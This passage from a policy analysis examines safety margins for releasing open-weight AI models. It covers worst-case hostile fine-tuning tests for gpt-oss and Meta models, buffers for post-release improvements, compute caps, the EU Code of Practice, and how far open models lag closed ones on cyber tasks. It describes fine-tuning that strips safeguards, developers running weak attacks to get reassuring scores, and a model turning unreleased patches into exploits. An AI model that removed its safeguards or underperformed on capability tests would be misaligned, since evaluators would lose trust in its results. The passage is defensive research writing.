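Like a fixed margin, a worst-case test needs a published limit. METR would ideally have developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

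### How much depends on o3's rating

Without a published threshold, the public case for releasing gpt-oss is that the fine-tuned model was generally no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. That case would be much weaker if the o3 rating was wrong.

The margin between gpt-oss and the High threshold is the distance from gpt-oss to o3 plus the distance from o3 to High. OpenAI has published evidence only about the first distance. The missing evidence matters less in cybersecurity, because Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as well below High. In biology, o3 was close to High and fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, so the total margin was probably small, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it.

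The scores are also imprecise. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide, especially for the cybersecurity tasks, so a three-point lead for o3 could be partly chance. Most of the biology tests use harmless tasks, such as debugging ordinary laboratory work, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Two models with equal scores might still differ in how much they would help someone build a weapon.

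The comparison with o3 can still be defended, because users already had access to o3 and OpenAI assumed that determined ones could get around its refusals. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, publishing gpt-oss gives attackers little new ability. But OpenAI could have withdrawn o3 or banned its users if the rating had proved too low, and it can do neither with gpt-oss.

The comparison also has the same problem as a "one tier below" rule, because the limit for weights would rise with every release if a developer always used its latest hosted model as the reference. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep using an old model such as o3 or state the limit as a score.

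### Meta's rule for open releases

Meta made worst-case testing a general commitment in its 2026 framework. If Meta might release a model's weights, or offer an API that lets customers fine-tune it, the company will first train the model in the relevant dangerous domains to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities.

Meta tests a model's cybersecurity capabilities more thoroughly the more access it plans to give. For internal use, it tests the base model. For an ordinary API, it adds tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and carry out long tasks. For an API with fine-tuning or an open-weight release, it also fine-tunes the model. The first cut-off, 75% on the simple hacking challenges, is the same in every case.

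Suppose a model solves 70% of one category with good tools and 80% after fine-tuning. Meta would rate it moderate or lower for an ordinary API, but provisionally high for an open-weight release. The ratings differ only because Meta prepares the model differently for each test, so its approach is closer to the single-limit scheme than OpenAI's was.

Meta treats a fine-tuning API like an open release at this stage because users can modify the model in both cases. That makes sense for measuring capability, but it leaves out Meta's greater control over an API. Meta can inspect the training data customers send and close their accounts, but it can't recall published weights. Any margin for that difference would have to be set separately.

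The framework also includes some protections against weak testing. Meta promises to let the model work on long tasks until its performance stops improving or it reaches the most text it can process. Staff will read records of the attempts to look for failures that would be easy to fix. That check would have been useful for gpt-oss, whose failures included misunderstanding the time limits on its tools. Meta also hides some tests from the teams that train its models, so they can't train for them.

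Meta does not say how much money, data or time it will spend on the hostile training, so either a few days of work or a million-dollar effort could satisfy the wording. Meta also says it may consider an attacker's costs, which could lead it to discount a dangerous result that was expensive to produce. OpenAI described its attacker more specifically, but the seven-figure budget it gave could still mean anything from $1 million to almost $10 million.

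### Few developers report the test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind except the one on gpt-oss, and they found that there was no standard procedure for running one. Two recent toolkits, including the one from Dombrowski and colleagues, make these tests easier to run, but neither covers every way someone could modify a model.

Z.AI, which publishes frontier weights, has since supported the idea. In its framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They do not mention such a test in their account of the staged GLM-5.3 release, so it is unclear whether Z.AI ran one.

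Cost is one likely reason for the gap between advice and practice. Few developers can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model, and many would lack the specialist data. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models that exceed the best closed ones, and only simplified checks for models well below that level. This would spare small developers the expense, but it requires a way to tell whether a model is well below the frontier in the dangerous domain and not just on general benchmarks.

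### Why a passed test still needs a buffer

If a developer raises a model's score to 65%, someone else might still reach 72%. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, because a failure shows that the model can cross the limit, while a pass shows only that one team did not get it there.

In the notation from the opening section, *c* is as-released capability, *u* is what fine-tuning can add and *L* is the limit. Let *û* be the gain the developer actually measured. Apart from statistical noise, *û* can't be larger than *u*. To be safe, the developer needs a buffer *b* that covers the part it missed:

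*c* + *û* + *b* ≤ *L*, where *b* is at least *u* − *û*.

Model A in that section scored 55% as released and 65% after hostile fine-tuning, so it passed a limit of 70%. If another team could reach 72%, the buffer would need to be at least seven points, and Model A would fail. Under the opening section's assumptions about attacks and harm, an increase from 65% to 72% raises expected harm from about $116 million to $193 million a year.

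Meta wants the training in such tests to find an upper bound, while OpenAI says its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds. The same test can give either bound, depending on the attacker. OpenAI's attempt is probably close to an upper bound on what a lone amateur could do, and a lower bound on what a rival AI company could do.

OpenAI probably did not miss much capability. It used its most effective training methods, which few attackers can match. Its model had already been trained extensively before release, so further training may have had little to add. In biology, taking the model's most common answer from several attempts at the same question did not help either.

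Wallace and colleagues left other possible gains untested. They say their specialist data was small and incomplete, and that the cybersecurity set contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used fairly simple scaffolding, although earlier studies had found that dividing work among several agents could improve performance.

They also did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They had some evidence that restoring it would not produce a quick gain, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much biological data. But this evidence is indirect, and Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in specialised biology models, harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and common techniques can recover it.

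Fine-tuning is also only one way to change a model. Casper and colleagues list others, such as merging two models or removing parts of one, and note that a safeguard may withstand one kind of change but fail against another. Testing every combination would cost too much. The results of fine-tuning also depend heavily on the data and settings, so a developer can get a reassuring score by choosing them badly.

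The buffer should be set for the most capable attacker who is willing to share a modified model, rather than for a typical attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. But Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can modify a model and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

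OpenAI's assumptions did not cover an actor with more resources than the attacker it described, and OpenAI did not ask METR to assess that case. Such an actor might not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights.

Developers that want to publish a model also have a reason to run a weak attack, because they benefit if it fails. Outside review helps, as the changes to gpt-oss's tests show, but METR advised on OpenAI's experiments and did not run its own. In a stronger check, an independent team would get the weights, a stated budget and enough time to try to beat the developer's score. The difference between the two scores would also give a first estimate of the buffer.

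None of these developers says how large the buffer should be. OpenAI's results suggest some amounts to include, such as the four points that other methods added in cybersecurity and the several points of noise in the scores. Those figures cover only one model and the methods OpenAI tried in 2025. A fine-tuned test can replace the part of the margin that a developer can measure, but the developer still has to choose a fixed allowance for the rest.

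## How much room should be left for improvements after release?

A worst-case test shows what a skilled team can get out of a model with the methods available at the time. People keep finding better methods, and anyone who holds the weights can apply them. A model released below the limit may therefore cross it two years later without anyone training a new model from scratch.

The buffer has to cover improvements made after release as well as anything the test missed. Developers can measure it in training compute or in points on a test. Hosted models need a buffer too, so it widens the gap between the deployment and open-weight release thresholds only if open-weight models need a larger one.

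### Why published weights need more room

A hosted model's buffer only has to last until the developer next tests the model. In the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, the company planned tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If it found it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses had become dangerous. A developer can keep testing a model after publishing its weights, but it can't respond to a bad result this way.

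A host can also block some improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues suggest in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor what customers build on a model and restrict features or access when an enhancement looks risky. Those controls work only on a hosted model. Outsiders also need the weights or a fine-tuning service to train a model further, though they can improve their prompts through an ordinary API.

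The size of the buffer depends heavily on how long it has to last. Suppose new techniques improve a model each year as much as tripling its training compute would. A hosted model that its developer retests every six months then needs a buffer of 3^0.5, or about 1.7. Weights that stay useful to attackers for three years need a buffer of 3^3, or 27, which is about 16 times as large. If the weights stay useful for only one year, they need a buffer of 3, less than twice the hosted model's. In general, if techniques improve by a factor *g* each year, the developer retests a hosted model every *t* years, and the weights stay useful for *T* years, the buffer for the weights is *g*^(*T* − *t*) times the buffer for the hosted model.

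The tripling is invented, and *T* is also hard to know, because it depends partly on how soon people can download something better.

### Turning later improvements into training compute

Davidson and colleagues studied post-training enhancements, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. To compare them, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. An enhancement with a gain of 5 improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute.

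A developer can use the same idea in reverse. Suppose it considers ordinary models acceptable up to a training compute of *C*, and later techniques are worth a *k*-fold increase. A model trained with *C*/*k* could then eventually match one trained with *C*, so the limit for publishing weights should be *C*/*k*. For *C* = 10^26 operations:

| Value of later techniques (*k*) | Limit for published weights |
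|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 operations |
| 10 | 1 × 10^25 operations |
| 30 | About 3.3 × 10^24 operations |

Davidson and colleagues cite common estimates of about 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4 and 2 × 10^24 for GPT-3.5. With *k* = 5, the developer could publish a model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4. With *k* = 30, it could publish one trained with only a little more compute than GPT-3.5. Training methods have improved, so a model trained today with either amount would be much better than its 2023 counterpart. But the choice of *k* still determines whether the developer can publish anything close to its best work.

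### What the 2023 estimates can support

Davidson and colleagues used only data from published papers. Most of the enhancements they examined had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning usually used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

In one case, researchers trained a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. In another, a model produced 100 answers to each mathematical word problem and a second model picked the best. The pair beat a model trained with 26 times the compute, although producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

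The gains varied widely between tests. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 times on one mathematics benchmark and 1,700 times on another. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their highest figures implausible, and they warned that a large gain can simply mean that extra training compute does little for that test. Their results support a *k* of at least 5 better than any particular higher number.

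Dividing *C* by *k* also assumes that a technique helps models of every size equally, but larger models often benefit more. Suppose a technique is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10 at 10^26 operations but only by 5 at 2 × 10^25. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then just reach the limit of 10^26, so the right cap is 2 × 10^25, and dividing by 10 would be too strict. A developer that tried the technique on much smaller models might find a factor of 2 and set the cap at 5 × 10^25, which would be too lenient. The developer therefore has to measure the gain near the cap.

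Attackers can also combine techniques. Gains of 5, 10 and 20 would multiply to a combined gain of 1,000, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that each added technique helps less than the one before. They had too little data to say how much less, or whether the total gain from post-training has a limit. If it does, the buffer never needs to exceed that limit, however long the weights remain available.

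These estimates are out of date because developers have since built many of the techniques into their models. GLM-5.3, for example, has adjustable reasoning and can call tools. A developer that applied the 2023 figures to such a model would count some gains twice. For a new release, *k* should cover only what people might add to the strongest version the developer has tested.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

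In 2023, Anthropic built in a buffer by designing its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the "effective compute" at which it expected a model to become dangerous. Effective compute is roughly the compute that training the same model would have taken without improvements in methods.

The factor of six came from the testing schedule. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If danger begins at 6 units of effective compute, the tests trigger at 1 unit. A model just below 1 unit passes, and Anthropic tests it again at just under 4 units. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 before the danger point, so training can continue while staff run the tests.

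The buffer was therefore meant to stop Anthropic from overshooting a threshold during training, not to address open weights. Anthropic thought its safety tests might be impossible to pass for models above the threshold if it released the weights, since users could fine-tune the safeguards away.

A developer could still use the factor of six as its margin for open-weight release. If it stopped training just below the trigger and published the weights, the whole margin would be left for later improvements. That would cover a technique that gave a fivefold improvement, but not a tenfold one.

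Anthropic also had to express the buffer as a test score. In its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks was the trigger. Anthropic chose the 50% figure to provide the buffer but gave no calculation linking it to a factor of six. It has since rewritten the policy several times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

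### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

More recently, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: tasks on a computer's command line | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0: a later version on which models score much lower | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| CyberGym: finding software vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 84.5 |
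| ExploitBench: attacking hardened software | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 |

A ten-point buffer would have covered the gain on CyberGym but only a third of the gain on ExploitBench. General benchmarks would have given little warning of either gain. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the new model scored only seven points higher on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines nine tests of economically useful work.

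Z.AI did not foresee the whole increase either, and acknowledged that cyber capability developed faster than it had expected. It had scaled up the training recipe from GLM-5.2, using AI agents to build many of the simulated workspaces in which the model practised. DeepLearning.AI reports that the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew beyond what its designers intended. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the company would hold the weights back for two weeks of further safety evaluation.

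If a model's developer can't predict how more training will change it, a buffer based on the developer's forecast may well be too small. Few outsiders could repeat Z.AI's work, since they would need a similar training system and many practice tasks, but only one capable team would have to do it.

ExploitBench scores also need care as a measure of danger, because a model can evidently gain many points before it can carry out the attacks that matter most. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, which scores 32.2, and found that it never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome in the test. The strongest proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

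To calculate *k* from the GLM results, Z.AI would also need to know how much its models improve on the same test when it increases training compute. Davidson and colleagues had that information for a mathematics test, where 200 times the compute added 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a technique that adds 8 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

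The answer depends heavily on that slope. If ten times the compute added 24 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.3's gain of 23.7 points would be equivalent to about 10 times the compute. If it added 12 points, the gain would be equivalent to about 94 times the compute, and if it added 8, more than 900 times. A developer that has test scores but no scaling curve is better off leaving the buffer in points.

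### More computing time for the same weights

A published model can also become more dangerous without further training, because users can let it work for longer. Evaluators limit the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model may process during a task. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) built the 32-step network attack whose results Anterola and colleagues compiled. They found that raising the token limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59%.

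At that rate, a model that averages 10 steps on the smaller budget could average almost 16 on the larger one. If the limit were 15 steps, the model would appear to be five steps below it when tested on the smaller budget, but could exceed it on the larger one.

A host can cap the number of tokens a customer uses, or charge enough to discourage long attacks. People who run downloaded weights are limited only by the cost of computing, which may fall. A developer can cover much of this risk by testing with a larger budget. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed about $1,000 for each attempt at a task, roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper while the weights are still useful, $1,000 will buy what costs $10,000 today, so a developer could test with $10,000 before publishing the weights. It would still have to guess how far prices will fall, but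 that is probably easier than guessing how much more capable the model will become.

### Buffers set in test scores

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. A developer can rely on cheap tests as long as its model scores well below both human experts and the frontier models of early 2024. The distance to those reference scores is the buffer. METR leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in, so the buffer has no standard size.

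It does list reference scores. On a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. A developer that filled in 50% as its threshold would leave a margin of 29 points below the experts. The same threshold would not leave that margin in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, where experts scored much lower on ProtocolQA.

METR does not discuss open-weight release, but two features of its template would suit open-weight models. The reference models date from a fixed period, so the limit doesn't rise with each new frontier model. A developer also can't use the simple initial tests for a model trained specifically on chemical or biological data, however low its general scores are. Other parts of the template work only before the developer publishes the weights. Once a model exceeds the initial limits, the developer must run fuller tests and repeat them after a fourfold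 increase in effective compute and at least every six months. It must also halt deployment if it can't put the necessary protections in place.

Meta's 75% cut-off on simple hacking challenges also leaves some room, because the challenges are much easier than the attacks they screen for. Each has a single target with few defences. To rate a model high, Meta would look for something like breaking into a corporate-scale network and completing the attack without setting off an alarm.

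Easier tests can give earlier warning than harder ones. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 4.6 on version 3.0, and it was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A developer that looked only at the harder tests would have thought the model was far from dangerous.

Meta does not explain why it chose 75%, or how much later improvement the screen allows for. The fine-tuning it does before publishing weights reflects only what Meta can achieve at the time, and the tools and scaffolding it adds are those in the "current ecosystem". A model that then scores 74% in every category needs no realistic attack test. Meta can revisit the decision to skip that test if it hosts the model, but once it publishes the weights, the decision has to remain right as tools improve.

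### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commits the developers that sign it to applying a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They must consider three kinds of uncertainty: capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people might get around or switch off.

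All three are greater for published weights, but the Code doesn't set a separate margin for open-weight models or a numerical margin for any developer. Developers must choose a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and report its details to the EU's AI Office. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one such condition could be a fine-tuning method that adds more points than the buffer allows.

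If a developer can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, the Code requires it to act before going further, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. None of these measures affects copies people have already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate risks much further ahead to meet the same requirement. The Code lists delaying publication of the weights as one possible safeguard.

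METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put the Code into practice. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training. It also fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This schedule would have required new tests between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, even though Z.AI did not change the base model. It would not have covered an outsider who made the same improvements to downloaded weights.

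The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

### Capping the compute of open models

A regulator could build the buffer into a simple rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That figure is *C* = 10^26 divided by *k* = 10, and it matches the threshold in the EU AI Act. Compute is easy to measure early, and developers can't lower the figure by running a weak test.

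The main objection is that compute predicts danger poorly. For example, a cap that counted only the base model's training compute would treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, although GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Counting post-training compute as well would help only if post-training used a lot of it. Many of the enhancements in the 2023 estimates used less than 1% of the original training compute, so they would barely move a model towards the cap. Davidson and colleagues concluded that rules for large training runs need to also cover post-training and deployment.

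Effective compute is meant to solve part of this problem by counting better methods as additional compute. But a developer has to estimate it from the model's capabilities. Anthropic's example was to track how well a model predicts a set of test text, which may be a poor measure of its skill at exploiting software. If the developer uses a more relevant test, the effective-compute cap becomes, in effect, a capability limit.

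A plain cap is easier to defend as a trigger for testing. A developer would have to run a worst-case test on any model above the cap and show how much room it had left for improvements after release. The developer could do less for a model below the cap, unless that model had specialised training in a dangerous field.

### Learning the size from earlier releases

Developers can better estimate the buffer by retesting older models. A developer could take a model it published a year or two ago, apply the best methods available now, and compare the result with the worst-case score it recorded at release. The difference is the buffer that the old model needed. The EU Code gives some support for this approach, since it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a safety margin should reflect.

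GLM-5.2 is a rough example of this exercise. Suppose Z.AI had set a limit of 50 on ExploitBench and a buffer of 20 points, so that a model could score at most 30 at release. GLM-5.2 would have passed with its score of 24.4. The same base model later reached 54.4, a gain of 30 points. A buffer large enough to cover that gain would have lowered the maximum to 20 or less, and GLM-5.2 would have failed.

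That probably overstates the buffer needed on top of a worst-case test, because hostile fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 might have revealed some of the 30 points before release. It may also understate the total gain, since people can keep improving GLM-5.3. One pair of models isn't enough to set the buffer, but a developer could repeat the comparison for each of its older releases and set the next buffer near the top of the resulting range.

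## How far behind the closed frontier should open releases stay?

Under a lag rule, a developer may publish weights only after closed models, whose weights stay private, have had the same capability for a set time, such as six months. By then, people have some experience of what that capability leads to, so the developer can draw on evidence. A developer that sets a buffer instead has to forecast what other people will manage to do with its weights.

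If *F*(*t*) is the capability of the best closed model at time *t* and *ℓ* is the required lag, a developer can publish a model at time *t* only if its capability is at most *F*(*t* − *ℓ*).

Open-weight models already trail closed ones as a result of competition, without any rule requiring it. Suppose open developers normally take five months to catch up. A required lag of four months would not delay them, while one of eight months would delay them by three. Comparing a proposed lag with the observed one therefore shows how much the rule would delay releases, but not how long the required lag should be.

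### Staying one generation behind

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks writes that some AI researchers have called for enforced gaps between closed and open releases, but he doesn't say how long they want the gaps to be. Brooks opposes such rules. He thinks OpenAI and Meta are moving towards the same practice without a written rule. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its more capable GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed.

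We can estimate OpenAI's gap using the research group Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The earlier OpenAI model with the closest score to gpt-oss-120b is o3-mini, which scores 141.6 and came out six months before gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't present six months as a rule, and it based its published case for the release on the worst-case tests.

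A developer could make the practice a rule by publishing each model's weights when it releases the next model. The wait would then depend on its release schedule. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, not counting a specialised coding model. Under this rule, it would have published the weights of the first four models 98, 28, 84 and 49 days after their release. A developer could also shorten the wait by releasing a minor update and calling it a new generation, so a fixed wait in months would be harder to manipulate.

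### How far behind open models are now

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This lag averaged four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, when the best open model was also 8 points behind on the index. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

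The lag is longer on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and ran longer simulated attacks, including the 32-step network attack discussed earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the 32-step attack. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months,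 down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
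| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

### Why the measurements differ

In Epoch's figures, open models appear to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The difference may be due as much to the methods and the models as to the subject tested.

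The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark data and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average general lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could plausibly be level with a more recent model.

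Epoch's daily average also includes the time between open releases. Suppose an open model matches a four-month-old closed model when it comes out, and no better open model appears for two months. The lag grows from four months to six, so Epoch's average is five months. AISI compares release dates, so it would report four months.

The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leaders in hacking, so its lag there was more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. Long attacks are closer to what a real attacker would want, but AISI treats those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks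 hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The estimates of the gap probably err in different directions. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. Both would make the true gap larger than Epoch's estimate. But AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities, so its tests probably understate them slightly.

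All of these measurements show how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open models have now. They can't show when open models will match today's best closed models. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

A lag rule would have to specify the test as well as the number of months. Under a five-month rule, GLM-5.2 would have met the requirement in June if the lag were measured on the long attack, but not if it were measured on the short tasks.

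### What the waiting time is for

The main justification for a lag is that it gives society time to adapt, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, before a capability spreads beyond anyone's control. While only closed models have the capability, their developers can see how people misuse it and ban those who do, and security teams can use the models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems.

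Tse and colleagues use a similar idea in their thresholds for Z.AI and Concordia AI. In their framework, a model crosses a threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb, so waiting helps only if defences improve in the meantime.

In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that many defenders, such as hospitals and utilities, lack the money or expertise to turn access to a model into better security. Operators that must keep their systems running all day also can't install every fix. Finding flaws faster can hurt these operators, because attackers learn about weaknesses that haven't been fixed yet.

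Epoch's researchers found a case of this in October 2026. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software makers that use the lag to fix flaws can still leave their users exposed if the updates reach them slowly.

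The lag should therefore give even the slowest defenders time to prepare if their failure would do serious harm. If hospitals need a year to secure their systems against a new kind of attack, a lag of four to seven months leaves them exposed for five to eight months. AISI calls the current window short but doesn't estimate how much time defenders need, so a required lag of six months is little more than a guess.

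Closed use can also make a capability look safer than it is. If six months pass without a serious incident, the capability may be harmless, or the developer's filters and account bans may have prevented harm. The lack of serious incidents is useful evidence only if investigators also look at how many attempts the safeguards stopped and what those attempts might have achieved.

### Turning months into capability

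To compare a lag with the other margins, a developer has to know how much capabilities improve in a month. A common shorthand is that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. Computer Weekly attributes that figure to AISI, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt repeat it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures something narrower, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI used tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

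Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimates that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimate is based on tasks that models complete half the time.

If task length doubles every *d* months, a lag of *ℓ* months corresponds to a factor of 2^(*ℓ*/*d*). AISI's observed lag of four to seven months gives these factors:

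| Doubling time | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 months (the rounded figure) | 2.0 | 3.4 |

With the rounded figure, if closed models could complete tasks that take an expert six hours, open models could complete tasks of about two to three hours. But danger isn't proportional to task length. AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours. A model that can handle 20 hours of work might finish it, while one that can handle about six hours, a factor of 3.4 less, might stall partway, and a partial attack may do little damage.

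The conversion also assumes steady progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, so a lag that includes their release covers a larger difference in capability than the table shows.

A developer that wants a particular margin in task length can calculate the lag from the doubling time. A factor of two requires a lag of one doubling time, and a factor of four requires two. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the margin from a six-month lag grows from a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. The developer could then shorten the lag and keep the same margin in capability. But hospitals would not be able to secure their systems any faster, so a lag meant to give them time to adapt should still be set in months.

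### No upper limit and no clear starting date

A lag rule delays the open release of dangerous capabilities but doesn't prohibit it. If closed models become able to help a novice make a biological weapon, a six-month rule allows anyone to publish weights with that ability six months later. A developer can solve this by adding a fixed limit on how dangerous an openly released model can be. The lag then applies only to models below that limit.

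The rule also needs a starting date, which is increasingly hard to identify. A company may keep a leading model internal for months, then give a few selected organisations access, and only later make it widely available. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of technology and security companies. A six-month lag would end in October if it began with restricted access in April 2026, but later if it began when the public could use a comparable model.

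A model can also be withdrawn after release. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reports in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (June 2026) that the US government forced Anthropic to turn off its newest models, even for its own staff. Nobody could learn from using those models during the suspension, so a clock meant to measure adaptation should not count that time.

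The best starting date depends on what the lag is for. Restricted access gives selected companies time to repair their software, but it reveals much less than broad hosted access about how ordinary criminals would use a model. A regulator that wants both repair time and evidence about misuse could measure the lag from the start of broad hosted access, and count time under restricted access only for the defenders who had it.

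Whichever date the regulator chooses, closed developers would gain some control over their open competitors. A company could delay the release of similar open models by keeping its own model internal. If open developers led in some field, no closed model would have started the waiting period, so the rule would block their releases indefinitely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a broader worry among critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

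### Brooks's case against keeping open models behind

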